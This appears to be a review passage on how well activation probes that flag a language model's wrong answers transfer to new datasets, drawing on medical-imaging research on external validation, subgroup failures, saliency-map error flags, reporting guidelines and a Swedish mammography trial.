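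Checking a probe's threshold takes fewer graded answers than checking how well it ranks answers. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 200 answers contains about 190 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. That is enough correct answers for a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, but too few wrong ones to distinguish a moderate loss of AUROC from chance.

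## Which training methods improve transfer

Retraining a probe for every new dataset requires grading new answers each time, so researchers have looked for training methods that make a probe work on datasets it has not seen. Jafar and colleagues compared many of these methods on their medical and reading-comprehension datasets. They held out one dataset at a time, trained on the others in its task family, and tested on the held-out one. For several methods, they also ran a control that removed only the component that was supposed to help.

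| Training method | Medical AUROC | Reading AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One other dataset | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other datasets pooled | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| Pooled, sparse autoencoder features | 0.635 | 0.721 |
| Pooled, 250 entries with the best pooled separation | 0.657 | 0.807 |
| Pooled, 250 entries with the most stable separation | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| Pooled, 250 random entries | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| Pooled, penalty for uneven loss | 0.669 | 0.790 |
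| Pooled, same optimizer without the penalty | 0.691 | 0.795 |
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.637 | 0.759 |

### Pooling datasets

Pooling means training one probe on all the available datasets. It helped in both families, as joint training did in *The Confidence Manifold*. On medical questions, the pooled probe did about as well as one trained on roughly 420 graded answers from the test collection itself.

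Some medical collections share a source, which could have inflated this result. But when Jafar and colleagues left out both related collections at once, the average score on the four affected collections barely changed. A more serious concern is that a predictor trained only on the words of the questions scored 0.58, and the pooled medical probe's lead over it is small enough to be due to chance.

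Pooling eight collections also gave the probe eight times as many examples, so the gain could come from the amount of data instead of its variety. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) controlled for amount by giving every probe 1,800 training examples. It scored probes by the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the answers the probe rates most suspect are removed. Random scores give 0, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a negative value is worse than random. The table shows averages over three short-answer datasets for probes that read a middle layer.

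| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None (the model's output probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With the amount of data fixed, training on a mixture that included the test task beat training on a single dataset from that task by 0.20 and 0.24. Mixing datasets from a different task gained only 0.03 and 0.09. Variety therefore helps by itself, but it helped much more when the mixture included the test task. The output probability, which needs no training, still beat every transferred probe in the table.

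### How broad the training data should be

An earlier study, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), supports the same conclusion. It trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA were right 51% to 54% of the time on those eight datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the broader collection raised accuracy to about 70%. Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added tasks, but ten examples per dataset (about 400 in total) worked about as well as 800 per dataset (roughly 33,000).

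Most of the wrong answers in that study were false multiple-choice options or texts that GPT models had written to sound convincing, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise how the researchers made the wrong answers. On XSum, a set of news summaries, adding XSum's own training examples raised the accuracy of one type of probe from 66% to 90%. A jump that large may mean that the false summaries, which GPT-4 wrote, have a recognisable style.

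How much variety a probe needs in its training data also depends on what it detects. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. These are not error probes, although ignoring an instruction is a kind of error. Each target covered four to six kinds of conversation, such as medical dialogues or moral dilemmas. When Checkervarty left one kind out of training, real examples of the other kinds still produced 95% of the usual improvement on it for high-stakes situations, 76% for harmful replies and 51% for instruction following.

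Checkervarty also gives a rule of thumb for planning a training set. Let K be the number of kinds, and T the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. A mixed training set then needs about R times as many examples as a set containing only the relevant kind, where

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 when T is 1, because examples of any kind can replace examples of any other, and R equals K when T is 0.5, because every kind then needs its full share of examples. For instruction following, K was 6 and T was 0.59 on real examples, so the rule predicts an R of 5.1. The measured value was 4.7. The rule's predictions were within a factor of two of the measured values on 12 of 14 real test sets.

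Transfer between Jafar and colleagues' medical and reading families averaged about 0.5. If the rule holds for error probes, graded medical answers would not reduce the number of graded reading answers a probe needs. Google's report on its Gemini misuse probes, cited by Checkervarty, likewise found that probes need diverse training data to generalize broadly.

### Keeping fewer entries of the hidden state

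Some entries of the hidden state might signal errors in every dataset, while others reflect only topic or style. To find the useful ones, Jafar and colleagues computed an F-statistic for each of the 2,560 entries. F is large when the difference between an entry's averages on wrong and right answers is large relative to its variation within each group. One ranking used F on the pooled data. Another, Stable F, divided the average of an entry's F values across the training datasets by their standard deviation, which favours entries that separate wrong from right answers about equally well across those datasets. They then trained the probe on the 250 top-ranked entries.

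On medical questions, Stable F raised AUROC from 0.627 to 0.689, but ten random selections of 250 entries averaged 0.678. The difference of about 0.01 is within the range of chance, so the gain is not good evidence for general error entries. On reading, the pooled ranking scored 0.807 and random selection 0.788, a difference also within that range. Only the pooled ranking's lead in average precision, 0.642 against 0.599, was larger than chance would readily explain.

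The chosen entries did not signal errors consistently either. F ignores direction, so an entry can rank highly even if its value is higher for wrong answers in one dataset and lower for them in another. Only 11% of the medical entries chosen by Stable F had the same direction in all eight training collections. A version that took direction into account raised this share to 58%, but its AUROC was 0.677, no better than random selection.

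Overfitting explains the results better. The full probe had 2,560 weights to fit on about 2,600 medical answers, or 1,300 reading answers, so it could easily learn quirks of the training datasets. A probe that uses a tenth of the entries is much less able to do so, and it probably loses a smaller share of the signal, because many entries carry similar information. A stronger penalty on large weights might work just as well. In all 14 tests of the full probe, tuning selected the strongest penalty that Jafar and colleagues tried.

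The improvement is useful whatever its cause. With 250 entries chosen by Stable F, the medical probe beat the predictor based on the questions' words by about 0.11, clearly more than chance would explain.

Other studies suggest that how flexible a probe should be depends on the amount of training data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* reports that a probe using only the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers beat logistic regression on new tasks in all three models, by one to five percentage points. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, had at most about 1,000 training answers per dataset and found that neural-network probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. Bhandari and colleagues found the opposite, but they had more than 600,000 training examples for each model, which makes overfitting much less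 likely.

### Penalising uneven losses

A probe that relies on one dataset's shortcut should do unusually well on that dataset. A method called V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, tries to prevent this by penalising uneven performance during training:

total loss = mean(Lₑ) + β · variance(Lₑ)

Here Lₑ is the probe's loss on training dataset e, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The loss grows as the probe's predicted probabilities move away from the grades.

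With a tuned β, the medical AUROC was 0.669, compared with 0.627 for ordinary pooled training. It rose to 0.691 when Jafar and colleagues set β to 0 and changed nothing else. The improvement therefore came from the optimizer, which helps limit overfitting by restricting the size of each adjustment to the weights and keeping the version that did best on validation answers from the training datasets.

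The penalty itself may have done slight harm, although the difference of 0.022 could be chance. Errors are easier to predict in some datasets than in others, so losses can be uneven even if the probe uses no shortcut. In that case, the penalty pushes the probe away from a good solution for no benefit.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features, so a probe might use one related to uncertainty and ignore those tied to a topic. Jafar and colleagues used a public autoencoder with 16,384 features, made for the same layer of Gemma-3-4B.

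Autoencoder features brought no reliable gain. AUROC rose by 0.008 on medical questions and fell by 0.042 on reading, and neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance. In an exploratory medical experiment that selected the best features, autoencoder features scored 0.660, below the 0.679 for entries of the ordinary hidden state. Jafar and colleagues also cite a broader comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which autoencoder probes generally did worse than logistic regression on ordinary hidden states, both on shifted data and with few examples.

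### Ungraded questions from the new dataset

Even without graded answers, an overseer usually has some questions from the new dataset. Covariance alignment, or CORAL, uses them to make the training data resemble the new data. The method removes the training data's pattern of variation, which its covariance matrix C_train records, and replaces it with the new dataset's:

aligned h = h · C_train^(−1/2) · C_new^(1/2)

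The researcher then trains the probe on the aligned hidden states with their original grades.

Jafar and colleagues tried this with 97 to 99 ungraded questions from each test set. For the medical probe with 250 entries chosen by pooled F, the average AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.691. Almost all of the gain came from MedRedQA, a set of patients' questions from Reddit, where AUROC rose from 0.539 to 0.819, but that test set contains only eight wrong answers. The average gain over the other eight test sets was 0.004, and on AfriMed-QA, which has 35 wrong answers, AUROC fell by 0.081.

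In other results, average precision on medical questions fell slightly, alignment added only 0.008 to the Stable F probe's score, and reading scores fell by about 0.01.

Alignment matches the overall variation in the hidden states, much of which has nothing to do with errors. If errors move the hidden state in a different direction in the new dataset, alignment can't detect this from ungraded questions. The sample was also small for the purpose, because 98 questions can show variation in at most 97 directions, while the probe used 250 entries.

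### A few graded answers from the new dataset

Adding one to ten graded answers from the new dataset slightly lowered the medical probe's score, from 0.619 to between 0.604 and 0.615, even though such answers show what errors look like there. Adding 50 raised the score to 0.641, which was still below the 0.678 reached by selecting 250 random entries with no new grades.

The weighting probably explains much of this. Jafar and colleagues gave the new answers the same total weight as the whole pool, so each of ten new answers counted as much as about 260 old ones. In a collection where 6% of answers are wrong, ten answers contain fewer than one error on average. The probe then adjusts strongly to a few correct answers and learns little about errors.

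These probes also used all 2,560 entries, which made them prone to overfitting. Jafar and colleagues did not test whether new grades help a probe that uses only 250 entries. On reading, 50 new answers gave a score of 0.783, but that score comes from combining the outputs of several probes and is no better than random selection.

Correct answers are easy to collect when errors are rare, but a large supply of them may not improve transfer. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this with spam. They trained probes on one to ten spam emails and either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750 of them. For the five best probes, the larger set of ordinary emails raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on other emails from the same dataset, but by only 0.012 on text messages from a different one. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the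 larger set slightly lowered AUROC on text messages.

### Balanced labels and better grades

Bhandari and colleagues designed their labelling scheme, in which the probe predicts whether an added "True" or "False" is correct, to remove shortcuts.

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Correct |
| Right | False | Incorrect |
| Wrong | True | Incorrect |
| Wrong | False | Correct |

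All four combinations were equally common in training, so neither the answer nor the added word alone predicted the label. On new datasets, these probes beat ordinary right-or-wrong probes in five of six comparisons. The largest gain was for Gemma on PopQA, from 0.54 to 0.65. On TriviaQA, the training dataset, the ordinary probes did better in two of the three models. One would expect this pattern if the ordinary probes had relied on shortcuts specific to TriviaQA.

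However, balancing doesn't remove every such shortcut. If 70% of long answers are wrong and 70% of short ones are right, a probe could predict "correct" whenever a long answer is followed by "False" or a short one by "True". It would be right 70% of the time without detecting errors. The neural networks that Bhandari and colleagues used can learn such combinations. A surface baseline given both the answer's length and the added word would show how much this shortcut matters.

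The reading position is another possible explanation. The ordinary probes read the end of the answer, and the new ones read the added word, where the model may already have begun to evaluate the answer. To isolate the effect of the labels, both kinds of probe would have to read the same position.

The grades used to train a probe can also limit transfer. Srey and colleagues compared automatic grades with a human's on 100 answers from SciQ, a school science dataset. A word-overlap rule agreed with the human 55% of the time, and a language-model judge agreed 94% of the time. On three question-answering datasets, probes trained on the judge's grades consistently had the highest AUROC.

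When answers are long, changing the grader can make a probe look like a complete failure. Stacey and colleagues trained one probe on grades from AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, and another on grades from a language-model judge. When AlignScore graded the test answers, the first probe had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.39 and the second −0.08, even though both were tested on the dataset they were trained on. An overseer should therefore choose a grader before collecting training data and use it in every test.

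### A new task family

The methods that worked best within a task family did not improve transfer between families. The medical probes of Jafar and colleagues averaged 0.500 on reading questions. Selecting entries by Stable F lowered the average to 0.415, and alignment lowered it to 0.460. In the reverse direction, a reading probe with selected entries scored 0.183 on AfriMed-QA. That is too far below 0.5 to be chance, so the probe had found a real pattern that reversed on the medical questions. Limiting overfitting can't correct this, because the pattern holds throughout the family the probe was trained on.

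Choosing which layer and tokens to read hidden states from improves transfer somewhat. Stacey and colleagues trained Llama probes on several datasets from a different task and found a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.35 for a middle layer and −0.14 for the last one. Averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens also worked better than using only the last token (0.25 versus 0.09). On the training dataset, the two methods differed by only 0.01, so a random split would not have shown which one transfers better.

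Srey and colleagues went further with their "internal variance" probe, which replaces the hidden state with three summary numbers. The first measures how much the average hidden states at different layers disagree in direction, the second measures how widely they spread, and the third is the entropy of the model's output. They trained on seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average AUROC for Qwen3-8B.

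| What the probe uses | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over layers and tokens | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Attention to the prompt compared with the answer | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| All three summary numbers | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Spread across layers only | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement in direction only | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Output entropy only | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The three numbers together lost almost no performance when the format changed. This is the most promising evidence of transfer to a new kind of task, although a new format doesn't always require a new skill. The result may not hold for other models, because the ranking of the features changed substantially on Gemma-3-12B. A high value of a single number can also predict errors in one dataset and correct answers in another, as the entropy scores below 0.5 suggest.

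The same researchers then trained probes on all seven datasets and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. Probes using the compressed features still had some predictive power, but no method was best across all three models, and some probes performed close to chance on particular subjects.

Combining the probe with the model's output confidence can also improve transfer. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, added four or five confidence measures to a probe's 4,096 hidden-state entries. Accuracy improved in 33 of 36 transfers. When they trained on reading comprehension with Llama-2-7B and tested on trivia, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78. When they trained on trivia and tested on Winogrande, a common-sense dataset, it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59. Ha and Vo didn't test the confidence measures alone,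 which might have done as well as the combination.

Stacey and colleagues built a predictor that relies on the probe for answers similar to the probe's training data and shifts towards output probability as answers become less similar. On short answers, it scored slightly higher on the training dataset than either the probe or output probability alone. On different tasks, it scored the same as output probability, 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma, so the probe added nothing. On long answers, output probability was no better than chance, and combining it with the Llama probe lowered the score on the training dataset from 0.32 to 0.20.

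## How medical imaging tests a model at new hospitals

The training methods tried so far have not made probes reliable on new task families, so an overseer still has to test a probe on new data. Radiology researchers have had the same problem since they found that networks can learn to recognise a hospital instead of a disease. They now have years of test results, several sets of reporting rules and a large randomized trial.

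### Five kinds of test

The easiest test uses patients whom the developers set aside from their own data, and harder tests change more of the conditions. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI for gynaecological cancers, points out that the easiest test, like a random split, shows only that a model is consistent within one dataset.

| Test | What changes | Problems it can reveal |
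|---|---|---|
| Internal test | The patients | Memorised training images |
| Later patients (temporal validation) | The period | New equipment, treatments or kinds of patient |
| Another hospital (external validation) | Scanners, staff, patients and often the labelling | Reliance on one hospital's habits |
| Prospective use | The model runs on patients as they arrive | Time pressure, unusual cases and staff who ignore or over-trust the model |
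| Randomized trial | Some patients get care with the model and others without it | No benefit to patients, or harm |

In machine learning, "validation" often means tuning a model on held-back data. In medicine it means testing a finished model.

The order of the table is only a rough guide to difficulty. Replacing a hospital's scanners may change its images more than moving the model to a similar hospital nearby. In *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that an external test supports a claim that a model generalizes only if the new data differ in clinically important ways, such as the scanner, the imaging protocol or the patients. They also argue that tests on stored images can't show how a model performs in a working clinic, where staff have little time and decide for themselves whether to follow the model.

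### How much accuracy models lose elsewhere

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed studies published between 2015 and April 2021. Of the 86 algorithms it covered, 70 did worse on outside data than on internal data. On a scale from 0 to 1, 42 algorithms lost at least 0.05, including 21 that lost at least 0.10. If internal and external results differed only by chance, about half of the algorithms would have done worse, so 81% is good evidence of a real loss. But the loss was often small, and 16 algorithms did no worse on outside data.

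Yu and colleagues found no study feature associated with a larger or smaller loss in performance, so a hospital could not have used these features to predict how well a model would perform on its own patients. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of work from 2015 to 2019, found an average loss of 6% across 77 studies.

Some losses were much larger than the average. *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification* tested six models on three outside datasets, where their AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.65. Three of the six models were published ones with reported AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.95.

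Several models held up well in more recent studies. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six models for CT or MRI scans. The table shows the four with published sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears. Each cell gives the internal result, then the external result.

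| Task | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or other pneumonia, chest CT | 0.91, 0.90 | 88%, 83% | 87%, 91% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 0.95, 0.91 | 96%, 95% | 68%, 67% |
| Throat cancer recurrence, MRI | 0.92, 0.88 | 80%, 74% | 91%, 93% |
| Neck fractures, CT | not given | 85%, 86% | 94%, 70% |

The median drop in AUROC was about 0.03. Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity falls most, but this conclusion depends largely on the fracture model, whose study had only 50 patients without a fracture. For the COVID-19 model, specificity rose and sensitivity fell by similar amounts while AUROC hardly changed, which suggests the main problem was the threshold.

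These six models may be better than most. The review included only studies that reported both internal and external results, and researchers may be less willing to publish a model that failed elsewhere.

A fall in accuracy can also mean that the new cases are harder. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* tested for this by giving radiologists the same images as the model. The model's AUROC fell from 0.953 on internal data to between 0.803 and 0.809 at two other hospitals, while the radiologists' average fell from 0.919 to 0.751 and 0.670. The model still scored higher than the radiologists, and much of its decline probably came from images that were harder for them too.

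A model can also do better at a new hospital. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes one whose AUROC rose from 0.864 on internal data to 0.931 at another clinic, possibly because the patients differed. Another model kept its AUROC, but its predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on the outside patients. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model does better on outside data, because the two datasets may share patients or the outside one may be unrepresentative.

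Measures that depend on a threshold or on the share of sick patients can fall much further than AUROC. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several networks on public X-ray collections other than the ones they were trained on. The network that did best on the NIH collection almost never reported disease on images from another hospital, where its sensitivity was 0.1% and its specificity 99.9%. How much performance fell depended more on the pair of collections than on the type of network.

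### How rarely researchers test elsewhere

Most published models have no external test result. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found an external test in 40 of 213 studies. Most of the 40 used a second public dataset, and some used only a different edition of the same dataset. Few tested on patients from independent hospitals. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found an external test in 2 of 61 studies.

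Suleman and colleagues searched for papers with the words "external validation" or "multicenter", but they excluded 211 of the 318 records they screened because the studies had no external validation.

The share of studies that include external validation varies widely between reviews, partly because the reviews select different kinds of study. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reports external validation in 75.8% of its studies, though many used data from nearby hospitals or images processed in similar ways. Because the selection criteria differ so much, comparing the reviews can't establish whether external validation has become more common.

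Tests on later patients and prospective tests are even rarer. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* mostly covers models that don't use images. Of its 169 studies, 21 tested a model on an outside group and none ran a separate test on later patients. Of the 13 breast-imaging studies in *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, eight had external data but only one was prospective.

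### Averages that hide failing groups

A model can pass an external test on average and still fail an important group of patients. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients with common conditions and 100 with a rare one. Model A correctly diagnoses 85% of the common cases and 80% of the rare ones, or 84.5% overall. Model B correctly diagnoses 90% of the common cases and 50% of the rare ones, or 86% overall. A hospital that compares only the averages will choose Model B, which misdiagnoses half of the patients with the rare condition.

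In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in several standard datasets. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 networks on images from four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested the networks on 71,433 images from a fifth. Networks that were more accurate on the original collections were usually more accurate on the fifth too (correlation 0.86).

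The team then searched for a subset of the new images in which this relation was as weak or negative as possible. They found one with 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, in which the correlation was −0.60. So on most of the new images, the networks that had looked better tended to do worse. Their gains on the other 23% were large enough to hide this in the average.

The correlation was near zero among the images that the most networks got wrong, so the search did not simply collect difficult or mislabeled images. The team chose the images with one set of networks and measured the correlation with another, so the search did not only fit the quirks of particular networks. Random subsets still showed the strong positive correlation.

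*Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), MIT's account of the work, quotes the senior researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The published result is weaker. It is a negative correlation, which means that networks with better average performance tended to do worse on the subset. It doesn't show that the best network did worst, or how large the difference was. The team also chose the subset by looking at which images the networks got right. The result proves that a good average can hide a large failing subset, but not that networks will fail on a group a hospital would naturally look at, such as women or older patients.

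The remedy for groups that a hospital can name is to report results for each one separately. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for each diagnosis. When it compares demographic groups, it gives each group the same mix of diagnoses and of positive and negative cases. Otherwise, the model could seem to perform worse for a demographic group only because that group had more hard cases.

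### An error monitor tested at three sites

All of these studies test the classifier itself. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) also tests signals meant to warn of a classifier's errors, so it is the closest medical counterpart to the work on error probes.

Researchers trained two networks, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the NIH. The test set had 21,834 other X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital in California and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked the test X-rays for 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and made 303,768 decisions in total. Panels of radiologists agreed on the labels for the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

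The networks ranked X-rays about as well at the new sites as at the old one. For the eight findings with labels at Stanford, the convolutional network's average AUROC was 0.857 at the NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. For the ten findings that the researchers could test in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because the Hanoi labels contained fewer mistakes. The transformer's results followed the same pattern.

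The thresholds, which the researchers had tuned on NIH data, did not transfer.

| Finding | Network | Sensitivity at the NIH | Sensitivity at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs | Convolutional | 42.4% | 0.8% (Stanford) |
| Enlarged heart | Convolutional | 40.9% | 13.6% (Stanford) |
| Collapsed lung tissue | Transformer | 49.5% | 70.0% (Stanford) |
| Scarring of the lungs | Transformer | 20.2% | 44.7% (Hanoi) |

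At Stanford, the convolutional network detected fluid in one of the 121 X-rays that showed it, although its AUROC for fluid was still 0.83. Sensitivity fell for some findings and rose for others, so each finding needed its own new threshold.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, depending on the network and site. Chapagai and colleagues compared two ways to identify the false ones. The first was the network's confidence, which they measured by how far its score was from the threshold and whether it gave a similar score to a mirror image of the X-ray. The second was a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the image that contributed most to the decision. Many developers show these maps to doctors, hoping the doctors will notice when a network has relied on the wrong part of the image.

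To turn a map into a number, the researchers computed its enrichment:

E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest fills)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, E is 1.5. If the heat is spread evenly over the whole image, E is 1. If saliency maps reveal errors, correct findings should have a higher E than false ones.

Before the analysis, the researchers committed to a main test of whether maps help detect errors beyond what confidence alone can detect. They fitted one error detector on NIH patients using confidence alone and another using confidence and enrichment, then compared the two on other patients. The table shows how well enrichment alone separated correct findings from false ones, and how much adding enrichment to confidence changed the detector's AUROC.

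| Site | Network | AUROC of enrichment alone | Change when added to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Convolutional | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| NIH | Transformer | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | Convolutional | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Stanford | Transformer | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | Convolutional | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Hanoi | Transformer | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The largest gain was 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. Distance from the threshold alone scored a modest 0.61 to 0.69, but it was still useful. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of the reported findings, the share of false ones fell by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site.

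Hanoi is the most informative case because enrichment carried some information there but still made the detector worse. At the NIH, after the researchers accounted for confidence, the convolutional network's findings were slightly more often false when the heat was concentrated on the chest, so the detector learned to treat concentrated heat as a warning sign. In Hanoi, concentrated heat went with correct findings, so the detector's rule was backwards there. Refitting the detector on labeled Hanoi cases corrected the rule, but the gain of 0.009 was within the range of chance.

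Much of this reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Within single findings, enrichment had a median AUROC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, barely better than chance. Suppose that maps for an enlarged heart are always concentrated on the chest. If most reports of an enlarged heart are correct at one hospital and false at another, concentrated maps will be associated with correct findings at the first and false ones at the second, even though the maps look the same. This is the same problem as provenance shift, with findings in place of datasets.

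The maps' failure has a simple explanation in the convolutional network. If M(u,v) is the map's value at position (u,v), before the usual step of deleting negative values, then

Σ M(u,v) = N · (z − b)

where N is the number of positions, z is the network's score for the finding and b is a constant. The map spreads the score over the image and is not a separate check on it. A confident false report needs strong apparent evidence, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a real disease. The location of the heat could still have contained extra information, but it contained very little.

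The maps were more useful for detecting missed findings, but only with local labels. Adding enrichment to a detector refitted at Stanford raised its AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. The convolutional network's detector gave enrichment a large weight at Stanford but almost none at the NIH, the training hospital, so the researchers could not have learned this weighting there. They recommend using local labels first to reset thresholds and confidence scores.

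The study tested only one way of summarising a map. It also didn't test how radiologists respond to the maps.

### What the guidelines require

Medical journals and reviewers use several checklists to judge studies like these.

| Guideline | Use | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting studies of prediction models | Describe the training and test data and how they differ, and report accuracy with its uncertainty, including for important groups of patients |
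| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging whether a prediction study is biased | Rate the choice of patients, the model's inputs, the outcome and the analysis |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy | Explain where the data came from, how the AI test works, how the researchers chose its threshold, and whether it may treat groups unfairly |
| CLAIM (updated 2024) | Reporting studies of AI in medical imaging | State how the researchers selected the final model, tested its robustness and tested it on internal and external data |

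TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and CLAIM are reporting guidelines. They set no minimum accuracy, and a study can follow them without testing its model on external data. In a completed checklist of this kind, *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (2026) answers "No" to the item on external data, explaining that its held-out hospitals belong to the same benchmark as its training data. The study still complies because it discloses this.

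PROBAST+AI goes further, because reviewers use it to decide whether they can trust a result. Brak and colleagues had two reviewers rate each study in their pooled analysis on the four points in the table, then rate its overall risk of bias as low, high or unclear. The dental review used the original PROBAST and a similar tool for diagnostic studies, and rated 48 of its 61 studies at high risk of bias.

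Full reporting is not yet routine, even with checklists. Missaoui and colleagues cite an evaluation that used another checklist, MAIC-10, in which studies averaged about 5.6 out of 10 and often left the validation items incomplete.

### Whether one outside test is enough

Suleman and colleagues want external validation to be mandatory for every model. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster and colleagues argue that even a successful external test proves much less than people assume, because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. A model's accuracy therefore varies too, and one good study cannot establish it. They conclude that researchers should build fewer new models and test the promising ones in many more places to find out how much the results vary.

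Brak and colleagues pooled 15 studies of models that outline brain tumours. The average overlap with an expert's outline was 0.871, where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval of 0.852 to 0.889. The range they would expect for a new study's result was more than four times as wide, from 0.788 to 0.953. The studies used different models, so the hospitals explain only part of the spread. Similarly, testing one model at more hospitals makes the average more precise, but the result at the next hospital may still be far from that average.

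Youssef and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own data before using it, because a test elsewhere can't show whether the model works on that hospital's patients. The hospital would then repeat the test regularly, much as software companies monitor programs already in use, to catch later changes such as a new scanner or a software update.

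The evidence supports checking a model's threshold on local cases. At Stanford, the convolutional network missed nearly every case of fluid in the lungs. A good ranking result would not have revealed this, but a small local sample with a few dozen such cases would have.

However, local tests are imprecise when cases are rare. Chapagai and colleagues had only 16 Stanford X-rays showing a collapsed lung. If a model detected 8 of the 16, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 28% to 72%. A small hospital might need years to collect enough cases for a useful estimate, and the model or the scanner could change in the meantime.

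Tests at many hospitals can supply those cases. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* describes an international study in which ultrasound models trained on images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries performed well across centres, scanners and age groups, and did better than both expert and non-expert examiners. Such a study gives a hospital good reason to try a model and shows roughly how much its accuracy varies. The hospital still has to set its own threshold and recheck it after each change.

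### Evidence from a randomized trial

The most direct evidence that a model helps patients comes from a randomized trial. A model that is accurate on stored images may still not help them, because doctors may ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one, and earlier detection may not change the course of a disease.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, reports the full results of such a trial in about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system estimated each woman's risk, and two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms while one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

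Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, and did not raise more false alarms. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so detecting more may not be a benefit. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include tumours that the screening missed and others that grew quickly after it. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether screening with AI was no worse than the standard method, not whether it was better.

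These results measure the work of radiologists and the AI together, which a test on stored images can't do. They don't include deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to measure. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the cancer news site ecancer. Most of that reduction came from dropping the second reading, so it would not carry over to countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

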